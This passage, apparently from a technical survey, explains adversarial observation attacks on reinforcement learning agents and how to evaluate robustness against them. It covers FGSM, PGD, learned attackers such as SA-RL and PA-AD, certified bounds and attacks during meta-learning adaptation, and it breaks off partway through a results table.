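Huang and colleagues published the first study of such attacks on trained agents in February 2017. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms and ran ten episodes for each result. In many cases FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more, which shows how sensitive the networks were. But pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image stores them in steps of about 0.004, which would erase a perturbation of that size. An attacker would therefore have to alter the frames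 after the software had converted them to real numbers.

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" also compared attacks of matched size under different norms. Each $L_1$ attack was allowed the same total change as an $L_\infty$ attack that moved every pixel by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 28,224 input values, this is enough to change about 28 pixels from black to white. These concentrated attacks did the most damage, and in Pong one of them added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed from a different agent were weaker, especially if that agent had been trained with another algorithm, but they still lowered returns significantly in most games.

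*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared FGSM with random noise on a Pong agent that saw one 42 × 42 frame at a time. FGSM was already effective at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, while uniform noise did little harm up to 0.02 and severe harm from 0.05. The ratio of about 50 between 0.05 and 0.001 is close to the factor of 42 that the linear calculation gives for 1,764 equally weighted pixels, but the match may be a coincidence. The noise ranged from zero to its limit, so it also brightened the whole image, and this constant shift accounts for three quarters of the noise's mean square.

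Their experiments on timing are more informative. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect, but computing a perturbation every tenth frame and keeping it in place until the next one worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. An effective perturbation therefore had to persist across frames but didn't have to match each one exactly.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes a single step to the edge of the budget $\varepsilon$. Suppose the loss rises as the error in one reading grows to 0.05, then falls, and is below its starting level at 0.15. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, FGSM steps past the peak and lowers the loss it was meant to raise. A larger $\varepsilon$ can therefore weaken FGSM, although it can never weaken the best possible attack.

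Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack on classifiers. For an $L_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at the clean observation or, more usually, at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
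3. Move every reading by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the budget, which here means clipping each reading to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of $K$ times.
6. Optionally restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In the example above, steps of 0.03 move the error to 0.03, then to 0.06, then back and forth around the peak. FGSM is the special case with one step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean observation. The number of gradient computations grows with $K$. With ten steps per observation, an episode of 1,000 observations takes 10,000 gradient computations, not counting restarts.

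The step size must be large enough for PGD to reach the edge of the budget. If $\alpha = \varepsilon/K$, the steps add up to exactly $\varepsilon$, so a reading that starts at its clean value reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With $K = 10$, one reversed step leaves it at $0.8\varepsilon$. A random starting point makes this worse, because a reading that starts on the wrong side can't reach the far edge. On a linear output, where FGSM is optimal, this version of PGD would achieve only 75% of FGSM's effect on average. Doubling the step size fixes this, since a reading can then cross the whole range.

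Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that PGD reaches nearly the highest loss that gradient methods can find. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any other attack that relies on gradients of the loss. Their experiments measured a classifier's loss on one image at a time. Even if the conjecture also holds for a policy at each step, maximizing the chosen loss may not lead to a low return over the episode.

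### Damage that builds up over several steps

FGSM and PGD both choose the perturbation for the current observation without planning ahead. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this makes them weak over long episodes, because an agent can often recover by taking other actions. The preferred-action and divergence losses also don't measure how much a changed action reduces the agent's reward. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, note that switching between two equally good actions does no harm. Similarly, an attack that reverses the runner's foot torque while the foot is in the air may produce a large divergence but barely slow the runner.

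A critic accounts for later costs, but only partly. The perturbation that minimises the victim's return is

$$\nu^*(s) = \arg\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,\tilde Q(s,a)$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the expected return if the attack continues at every later step. An ordinary critic estimates $Q^\pi$, the expected return if the agent receives true readings from then on. The difference matters if the agent could recover from one error but not from two. Suppose a large push costs the runner 5 units of reward at once, and a small push costs 1 but leaves it leaning forward, so that a second small push tips it over and costs 500. An attacker guided by $Q^\pi$ sees costs of 5 and 1 and chooses the large push each time. After two steps it has cost the runner 10, when it could have made it fall.

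The timing of a perturbation can matter as much as its direction. Kos and Song tried attacking only when the agent's value estimate exceeded a threshold, which in Pong means that the agent was close to scoring. This rule needed no training. It used about 120 perturbations per episode and was much more effective than about 125 evenly spaced ones.

### Gradients that mislead

*Gradient masking* makes a network's gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network correspondingly more robust. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes three forms. Gradients may be missing or wrong, for example because a defence rounds the readings. They may also depend on randomness at test time, or be too small or too large to use. In each case, a gradient attack can fail even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget.

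*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs that this has happened in a classifier, but cautions that the list may be incomplete. Each sign has a counterpart for agents.

| Warning sign | Corresponding test on an agent |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterated one | Run FGSM and PGD on the same recorded observations and compare the losses they reach |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | Estimate the slope from the policy's outputs alone, or borrow perturbations from another agent |
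| Attacks with no limit on size still fail | Raise $\varepsilon$ until the readings are useless, and check that the return falls to that of an agent acting blind |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Draw many random perturbations of one observation and see whether any raises the loss further |

The first comparison must use recorded observations because two attacks on a live agent soon lead it into different states. If PGD reaches a higher loss than FGSM but FGSM causes the lower return, the loss is a poor guide to return. If PGD reaches the lower loss, the problem is in its settings or in the gradients.

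It is also suspicious if a multi-step attack does far better than a reasonable one-step attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes that in this case the gradient at the clean input is probably not a useful direction. Some of the networks it identified as masking their gradients were trained specifically against one-step attacks.

Something similar may have happened in Pong. After Kos and Song retrained their agent on noisy or FGSM-perturbed frames, it resisted FGSM, even at perturbation sizes not used in retraining. But when they mapped the actions it chose for frames around a clean one, the map seemed more fragmented than before. When the map is fragmented, the gradient at the clean frame is a poor guide to the agent's actions on nearby frames, so FGSM could fail even though some of those frames still change the action. Kos and Song warn that other attacks might still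 succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training an image classifier with random-sign noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. Its error rate under attack was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

Giving an attack more computation is a partial check on its strength. Zhang and colleagues raised PGD from 10 steps to 50 on their most robust Atari agents, and the rewards fell no further. This suggests that the search had converged, though possibly on a poor solution. Oikarinen and colleagues' *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* uses bounds instead of searching for a perturbation, so masked gradients don't affect it. At each step, it calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every reading within the budget, lists the actions that are possible under those bounds, and takes the one that the agent rates lowest. The method only covers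 discrete actions, loose bounds may admit actions that no real perturbation could cause, and it picks the worst action at each step without planning ahead.

### Reading the results of RoAd-RL

In *RoAd-RL* (June 2026), Mohan, Kriegl and Schön released a software library for these tests and a benchmark whose results include several of the patterns above. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and SAC to land a spacecraft in LunarLander, which gives the agent 8 readings, and to drive in Highway, which gives it 25. They attacked these agents with FGSM, ten-step PGD and JSMA, which perturbs only the most influential readings (two at a time by default).

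The budgets were 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. At each budget, every agent ran 40 episodes for each of three evaluation seeds. The score is the area under the curve of return against $\varepsilon$, divided by the same area for the unattacked agent, so 1 means no loss. These are the scores without any defence:

| Environment | Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
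| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

FGSM hurt the LunarLander DQN more than PGD did. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step was enough to cross a sensitive decision boundary. But the library's default step size of $\varepsilon/K$, combined with its optional random start, can make PGD weaker than FGSM even on a linear network. An evaluator should double the step size, add restarts and compare the losses reached before drawing conclusions about the agent. The 0.055 gap between the two attacks may also be partly chance, since each budget had only 120 episodes.

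For SAC, the order reversed, and PGD did far more harm than FGSM. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the smooth policies of actor-critic agents, which iterated attacks can exploit. At least two other explanations are possible. Mohan and colleagues describe the attack's objective only as policy loss. If this loss measures the distance from the clean action, its gradient is zero at the clean observation, so FGSM would do almost nothing, while PGD from a random start would work. The norm may also contribute, because the library uses $L_\infty$ budgets for discrete actions and $L_2$ budgets for continuous ones. A full sign step on 8 readings has an $L_2$ length of $2.8\varepsilon$, so FGSM must either exceed an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ or shrink its step. The first things to check are the size of FGSM's gradient and the length of both perturbations. Because the norms differ, SAC's scores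 also aren't comparable with DQN's at the same $\varepsilon$.

The LunarLander PPO agent scored above 1 under every attack, but Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the agent was weak to begin with. Its best average reward in training was 122.5, against 273.4 for DQN. Its clean return in the benchmark was probably even lower, because it scored −16.6 with one defence switched on, which would require an average return of about −2,000 if the clean return were 122.5. If the clean return were 30, a score of 1.47 would mean a gain of only 14 points. An evaluator should first confirm that the agent can do the task, and should report raw returns next to any ratio.

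PPO on Highway scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with and without each of the six defences. One of those defences, which replaces readings flagged as suspicious, cut SAC's score on Highway below 0.2. The episode seeds don't depend on the attack, so an agent that takes the same actions will get exactly the same return. Most likely, the PPO agent's actions hardly depend on its readings, or the altered readings never reached it. To tell these apart, an evaluator can feed the agent blank or scrambled readings and count how often its action changes. If the agent ignores its readings, its score is little evidence of how an agent that uses them would perform.

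SAC on Highway also scored about 1 under attack, but the defences hurt its performance, which shows that it does use its readings. The attack budget may have been too small. An $L_2$ budget of 0.05 spread evenly over 25 readings moves each by 0.01. Raising the budget until the return falls would show whether the attack works.

The scores for defended agents need a further check. Averaging the last three observations raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. But RoAd-RL gives the attack the observation and the policy, not the defence, so its gradients apparently don't account for the averaging. An attacker who knew about the averaging could compute gradients through it, or hold each perturbation for several steps, as Kos and Song did in Pong.

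## Learned attackers

A defence such as averaging the last three observations can mislead an attacker that calculates gradients without accounting for the defence. A learned attacker avoids this problem because it trains by trial and error against the complete agent, including its defence.

### The attacker's decision problem

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that a victim with a fixed policy $\pi$ and its environment together form a new Markov decision process. The best policy in this process is the strongest possible attack on that victim. The process has these parts:

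- The state is the true state $s$.
- The action is the false reading $\hat s$ that the attacker shows the victim.
- The next state has probability $\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$, because the victim acts on the false reading and the environment responds from the true state.
- The reward is minus the victim's reward. Readings outside the permitted set $B(s)$ earn a large penalty instead, so the best attacker never uses them.

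A finite Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The strongest attack on a fixed policy therefore exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. The victim's worst-case value satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

If the problem is small and its dynamics are known, a program can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $\tilde V$ and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side computed from the current guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls at least a hundredfold in 44 passes.

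### An optimal policy that an attacker can defeat

The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an example in a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from cell to cell. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while entering a trap gives a reward of -1. The agent follows the exact best policy, stored as a table with one entry per cell. The attacker may report any of the four neighbouring cells to the agent in place of the true one.

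Without an attack, the agent walks to the target and scores 1. Under the strongest attack, it repeatedly enters a trap and never reaches the target, so its total reward falls without limit.

This agent fails because the right move in one cell can be the wrong move in the next, and it cannot tell which cell it is really in. It has no neural network whose errors the attacker could exploit. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish two weaknesses: a network may react erratically to small changes in its input, and a policy may depend on information that an attacker can falsify. Making the network smoother directly addresses only the first.

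Memory can help with the second. Zhang and colleagues computed a policy for the same gridworld that takes past readings and actions into account, using a controller with eight internal states. It scored almost perfectly against the same attacker, presumably because it can detect readings that don't fit its recent moves. However, that attacker had learned to beat the old policy, so a proper test would require an attacker trained against the new one.

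### Training the attacker

A table won't work for HalfCheetah, whose states are continuous. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a neural network as the attacker, a method that later papers call SA-RL. The training loop is as follows:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and draws a shift $\Delta$.
2. The procedure projects $s + \Delta$ onto the permitted set. For an $L_\infty$ budget, it clips each reading to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value.
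3. The victim, whose weights stay frozen, receives the result and chooses an action.
4. The environment returns the victim's reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
5. The procedure stores $s$, $\Delta$, $-r$ and $s'$.
6. After a batch of such steps, a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the attacker's network, and the loop starts again.

No step of the attack uses the victim's gradients, so masking them doesn't protect the victim. Giving the victim memory as a defence complicates the attack, because the best perturbation may then depend on what the victim remembers. When Zhang and colleagues attacked agents that had recurrent networks, they gave the attacker one too.

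Because the attacker maximises its return over many steps, it can learn to make the runner fall with two small pushes instead of one large one.

Clipping makes the attacker harder to train, because once a shift exceeds $\varepsilon$, increasing it further changes nothing and the attacker gets no signal about whether to increase or reduce it. The number of readings is a bigger obstacle. An SA-RL attacker must choose one number per reading at every step, or 28,224 numbers for a stack of Atari frames. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, argue that this makes SA-RL impractical for agents that take images as input.

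The 2021 comparison on meta-trained agents used a generative adversarial network (GAN), rather than reinforcement learning, to train its attacker.

### Robust Sarsa and PA-AD

Robust Sarsa, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, learns a critic and leaves the choice of perturbation to gradients. Sarsa is a standard method for learning action values from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The tester records such sequences while the victim acts on true readings, and then trains a critic $Q$ to minimise

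$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum is small if $Q$ agrees with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action. The second penalises $Q$ for changing sharply when the action changes slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The set $B(a_i)$ contains these nearby actions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

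The penalty is needed because the attack follows the critic's gradient. A critic can be accurate for the victim's usual actions but wrongly give very low values to actions close to them. Without the penalty, the attack could then steer the victim towards actions that do little harm. Once the critic is trained, the attacker runs an ordinary critic attack, with several gradient steps on each reading. This works even on PPO agents, because the tester supplies the $Q$ network.

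Robust Sarsa trains its critic on a victim that receives true readings, so the critic, like any ordinary one, can miss combinations such as the two small pushes.

PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues introduced, keeps the long-term planning of SA-RL but gives the learner fewer numbers to choose. It starts from the observation that a false reading affects the environment only through the victim's action. Showing the victim $\hat s$ in state $s$ has the same effect as replacing its action distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ with $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$. The method divides the work between two components:

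- The *director*, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the state and proposes a direction in which to change the victim's action. For HalfCheetah it might propose less torque on the back thigh and more on the front foot.
- The *actor*, which involves no reinforcement learning, uses the victim's weights to find a permitted reading that moves the action as far as possible in that direction.

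Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack lies on the outer boundary of what the permitted readings can make the victim do. The director therefore only has to learn the direction, and the actor pushes as far as the budget allows. The proof assumes that the actor finds the farthest point. In practice the actor approximates that point numerically, so a victim with masked gradients could weaken PA-AD without affecting SA-RL.

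| | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | The value of the victim's actions | Which shift to apply | Which way to push the victim's action |
| How it finds the reading | Gradient steps on the critic's value | Network output, then clipping | Separate calculation for each state |
| Needs the victim's weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accounts for its own later attacks | No | Yes | Yes |
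| Numbers the learner outputs per step on HalfCheetah | 1 | 17 | 6 |

### The same runner under six attacks

The 2021 results of Zhang and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much an agent's measured robustness can depend on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested two HalfCheetah agents, one trained with ordinary PPO and one with SA-PPO, which penalises changes in the agent's action under small perturbations. Each attack had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.15 and ran for 50 episodes on each agent.

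| Attack | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 3,632 |
| Critic | 5,761 | 3,589 |
| Uniform random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 |
| Maximal action difference (policy divergence) | 1,836 | 3,624 |
| Snooping | 1,637 | 3,616 |
| Robust Sarsa | 489 | 3,283 |
| Learned attacker (SA-RL) | −660 | 3,028 |

A snooping attacker uses 100 recorded episodes to train a model that imitates the victim, computes policy-divergence perturbations for that model, and applies them to the victim. This attack did about as much harm as the same attack with full access to the victim's weights.

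Under random noise, the ordinary agent still scored 5,486 and SA-PPO scored 3,619, so a test with noise alone would have favoured the ordinary agent. The learned attacker reversed that ranking, reducing the ordinary agent's score by 7,777 points and SA-PPO's by 604. The Robust Sarsa attack left the ordinary agent with a small positive return, while the learned attacker made it run backwards.

Part of the gap between attacks comes from how many versions of each were tried. The Robust Sarsa figures are the lowest from 30 different critics, and the learned-attacker figures are the lowest from 100 to 200 attackers trained with different settings.

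Results from different papers can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the agent. The 2020 and 2021 papers both report an ordinary Hopper agent with a clean return of about 3,167 and a standard deviation of about 542, so they probably tested the same agent. Random noise with the same nominal budget lowered its return to 2,915 in the first paper and 2,101 in the second. With 50 episodes each, that difference is too large to be chance, so the two tests probably applied the noise differently.

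### Thousands of attackers for each agent

In September 2026 Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reported a much larger search. They compared eight methods of robust training on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each method in each environment, they trained 2,328 attackers:

| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers, with three seeds each | CPU-hours |
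|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

The 24 cases took about 33,000 CPU-hours in total. Each SA-RL or PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, the same number as the victim. Including Robust Sarsa, the attackers for a single victim used about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as the victim.

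The search exposed a severe weakness in a HalfCheetah agent trained with WocaR-RL, a method that encourages actions with a good estimated worst-case return. Its clean return was 5,666, and the strongest attacker lowered it to −89. Adding a penalty on changes in the action, as in SA-PPO, produced an agent with a clean return of 4,786, and its return never fell below 4,397 under any of the three attacks.

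Andam and colleagues chose victim agents with good clean returns, tested them against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discarded those that did badly. They then ran the full set of attacks on the remaining agents and, for each training method, reported the one that performed best under attack. A typical agent from the same training would probably do worse than the published figures. Some agents may also have been chosen because the attackers happened to train badly against them. In their 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues instead trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

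The scores also leave out part of the damage. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the returns. If an attack made the robot fall in one episode out of five, this average could exclude all of those falls.

### No attack is always the strongest

Of the 24 victims, Robust Sarsa reached the lowest return on 13, SA-RL on eight and PA-AD on three, although PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust Sarsa. Many of the margins are tiny, but some are large. (In the table, RaC marks Andam and colleagues' own methods, which treat robustness as a constraint during training.)

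| Victim | Clean return | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| Hopper, WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,338 |

A tester who used only Robust Sarsa would have measured a loss of about 900 points for the RaC-SA walker, less than half of the 1,900 it lost under SA-RL. Using only SA-RL would have understated the RaC-Mono walker's loss, at about 1,300 points instead of 2,800.

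Sun and colleagues had reported that PA-AD outperformed earlier attacks in all their experiments. The contrast may come from the number of readings, since PA-AD saves the learner less work on robots with 11 or 17 readings than on images. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, where they attacked ten agents on each of four robots. On HalfCheetah, which has 17 readings, the best SA-RL attacker beat the best PA-AD attacker on eight of the ten agents. On Ant, which has 111 readings, the best PA-AD attacker won on six. Each score averages only 20 episodes, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

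An attack that needs no training of its own can lower an agent's return more than a learned attacker does. One HalfCheetah agent in the same study had trained with SAC in alternation with a learned attacker. PGD on the agent's own $Q$ network lowered its return from 7,487 to 1,823, while the best learned attacker lowered it to 2,052. Another HalfCheetah agent's return fell from 6,027 to 4,647 under PGD and to 5,216 under the best learned attacker. SAC's $Q$ network predicts long-term returns, and PGD can use it directly.

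### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Even SA-RL, which has the right objective, gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Its attacker is a neural network that only approximates the best policy in the attacker's decision problem, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe it. Training may stop too early or converge to a mediocre strategy.

An optimal attacker would lower an agent's return at least as much as any other attack with the same budget. In the full results of Zhang and colleagues in 2021, however, the Robust Sarsa attack lowered the return more than the learned attacker did for five of the 28 agents. Unless those differences are due to chance, even the best of the 100 to 200 attackers trained against each of those five agents was not optimal.

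A poorly trained attacker makes the victim look more robust than it is. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with both PPO and SAC, and for some victims the choice of algorithm changed the conclusion.

| Victim | Clean return | SA-RL trained with PPO | SA-RL trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, Robust-PPO | 4,323 | 4,101 | 293 |
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 3,018 | 871 | 2,828 |

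Tests with PPO attackers alone would have suggested that the walker loses only 5% of its return under attack, but the SAC attacker reduced its return by 93%. On the hopper, the SAC attacker was the weaker one. Robust Sarsa, PGD and the PPO version of PA-AD also left the walker with a return above 3,900, so agreement among several attacks would have been misleading too.

Undertraining the attacker may favour robust agents in particular. An attacker learns from differences in the victim's reward, and its poorly chosen early perturbations hardly change the reward of an agent that tolerates small errors. The attacker may need more training to find perturbations that work against such an agent. If a tester gives every attacker the same number of training steps, some of the apparent advantage of robust training could come from this slower start.

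Training more attackers and keeping the lowest return usually tightens the bound on the agent's worst-case return, though the minimum of many noisy averages tends to be too low. An attack can show that no other attack would lower the score further only if it reaches the lowest possible score. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, ten-step PGD did this to an ordinary DQN agent in Pong, lowering its score from 21 to −21, the game's minimum.

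### Certified lower bounds

A certified lower bound is a return that no permitted attack can push the agent below, including attacks nobody has tried. It is calculated from the agent's network, so it doesn't depend on how well an attacker was trained. An attack and a certified bound together give a range for the worst-case return. For example, if the strongest attack tried reduces an agent's return to 3,000 and the certified bound is 2,800, the worst-case return lies between the two.

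For a linear policy, the calculation behind FGSM gives the largest possible change in each torque. For neural networks, *convex relaxation* encloses each hidden unit's response between simpler bounds and carries these bounds through the layers. This gives an interval that contains the output for every permitted reading. The interval is usually wider than the true range, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that a harmful perturbation exists.

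For agents with a few discrete actions, Zhang and colleagues report an *action certification rate*, the share of actions in a run that provably cannot be changed by any permitted perturbation. One Pong agent, trained to keep its preferred action under PGD, scored a perfect 21 both without an attack and under ten-step PGD. But its certification rate was zero, so its true worst case remained unknown.

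Certifying individual actions doesn't always guarantee the return. If every action in an episode is certified, an attack can't change the episode. But if 99% are certified in an episode of 1,000 steps, the attacker may still change the other ten. The first change can take the agent into states that the clean run never visited and its certificates don't cover.

A general bound on returns does exist. Andam and colleagues derive a corrected version of the one from 2020:

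$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Big[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the clean discounted return minus the worst-case one. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, and $d^\pi$ weights states by how often the unattacked agent visits them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction only raises the constant from about 19,800 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$. Averaging over visited states matters more, because a single fragile state could determine the original bound for the whole policy. But a tester has to estimate the average from sampled states, which adds some statistical uncertainty.

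Even the corrected bound is very loose. Suppose an agent earns $R_{\max}$ on every step, so its discounted return is $100R_{\max}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound guarantees a return of at least $80R_{\max}$ if the average distance is 0.1%, but only zero if it is 0.5%. For a single torque drawn from a Gaussian, a distance of 0.1% means the attacker can shift the mean by only 0.25% of the standard deviation. Few useful controllers are likely to be that insensitive to their sensors.

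A tighter approach follows the consequences of each action. It lists the actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ that permitted readings could cause in each next state and assumes that the attacker picks the worst one:

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', a')\Big]$$

Solving this equation gives a true lower bound if the environment is small and fully known and the list includes every reachable action. On a robot such as HalfCheetah, a neural network has to estimate $Q_{\text{wc}}$ from experience, and the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. WocaR-RL uses such estimates to train its agents, including the HalfCheetah agent that fell to −89.

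## Perturbing an agent while it adapts to a new task

Most of the attacks and bounds above assume that the victim's policy is fixed, which isn't true of an agent that is still adapting. A false reading can change both what the agent does now and what it learns about the task, which affects its later actions.

### Four test conditions

A tester can perturb the adaptation phase, the scoring phase, both or neither. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) uses *poisoning* for attacks on the examples a classifier adapts to, and *evasion* for attacks on the examples it then classifies. The same terms apply to agents. The returns in the table are invented.

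| Adaptation | Scoring | What the return measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | How well the agent adapts and acts without interference | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| perturbed | clean | Poisoning: whether the agent learned the wrong task | 420 | 960 |
| clean | perturbed | Evasion: whether an agent that learned the right task acts badly on false readings | 950 | 430 |
| perturbed | perturbed | The combined effect | 400 | 400 |

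If the tester ran only the last condition, both agents would show a loss of 600. But agent A has learned the wrong task, so it needs better adaptation data. Repairing its sensors after adaptation would only bring it to 420, and it would stay there until it adapted again. Agent B has learned the right task and would return to 960 as soon as its readings were correct, so it needs a policy that is less sensitive to its input.

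To fill in the table, the tester adapts the agent twice on each task, once with clean readings and once with perturbed ones, then scores both adapted agents with clean and with perturbed readings. This is simple with MAML, whose adapted weights don't change during scoring. An RL² agent's hidden state keeps changing, so a false reading during scoring can corrupt what the agent has learned as well as affect its current action. The tester can separate these effects by running the network twice from the same hidden state at every step, once on the false reading to choose the action and once on the true reading to update the hidden state.

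Perturbing MAML's adaptation phase harms the agent in two ways. The agent acts on false readings, so its trial episodes may contain less useful experience. The update also pairs each action with the wrong observation. Suppose the agent's average torque is $w \cdot o$ for a single reading $o$, and more torque would have earned more reward when the true reading was 0.1. With clean data, the policy gradient raises $w$. If the attacker reports −0.05 instead, within a budget of 0.15, the gradient lowers $w$, because at a negative reading a lower weight gives more torque. In the scoring phase, the agent then reads 0.1 correctly and applies less torque than it did before adapting.

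### A toy example: averaging 20 readings

Suppose an agent on a line has to stop at a goal. In the adaptation phase, it takes 20 readings of the goal's position and averages them. In the scoring phase, at each step it reads its own position and moves a tenth of the apparent distance to its estimate of the goal. Any reading may be wrong by up to 0.5.

Independent uniform noise within ±0.5 has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.289. Averaging 20 readings reduces this to $0.289/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.065, and averaging 80 reduces it to about 0.032. A constant shift of 0.5 leaves an error of 0.5 in the average, however many readings are taken.

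| Adaptation | Scoring | Typical miss with independent noise | Miss with a constant shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0 | 0 |
| perturbed | clean | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| clean | perturbed | 0.066 | 0.5 |
| perturbed | perturbed | 0.092 | 0 or 1.0 |

The last entry depends on the direction of the shift in each phase. If the shift is the same in both, the agent judges both the goal and itself to be 0.5 farther along the line than they are, so it stops exactly at the goal. A tester who perturbed both phases this way would report no loss, even though either shift alone would make the agent miss by 0.5. An attacker who reversed the shift between the phases would make the agent miss by 1.0.

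The constant shift is also the attack that moves the average the most. All 20 readings have the same weight, so FGSM moves them in the same direction. An attacker who could alter only five readings could move the average by 0.125.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

Researchers first measured poisoning and evasion separately in few-shot classifiers, which learn new image categories from a few labelled examples. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) let classifiers adapt to clean images and then perturbed the test images. A MAML classifier that had adapted to five photographs per category classified 60% of clean test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.03% under 20-step PGD with pixel changes of at most 8/255.

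Letting the classifier adapt to adversarial images raised its accuracy under attack to only 1.55%. Attacking the test images throughout meta-training raised it to 23%, though accuracy on clean images fell to 33%. Also perturbing the adaptation images during meta-training did not help further. The classifier's resistance to evasion thus depended mainly on what it had learned before the new task.

*Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested the opposite condition. Its MAML classifier adapted to 25 labelled photographs, five from each of five categories. The attacker could change some of these photographs by up to 8/255 per pixel but couldn't alter the test images. The accuracies after one adaptation step were:

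| Adaptation images altered | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy with the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
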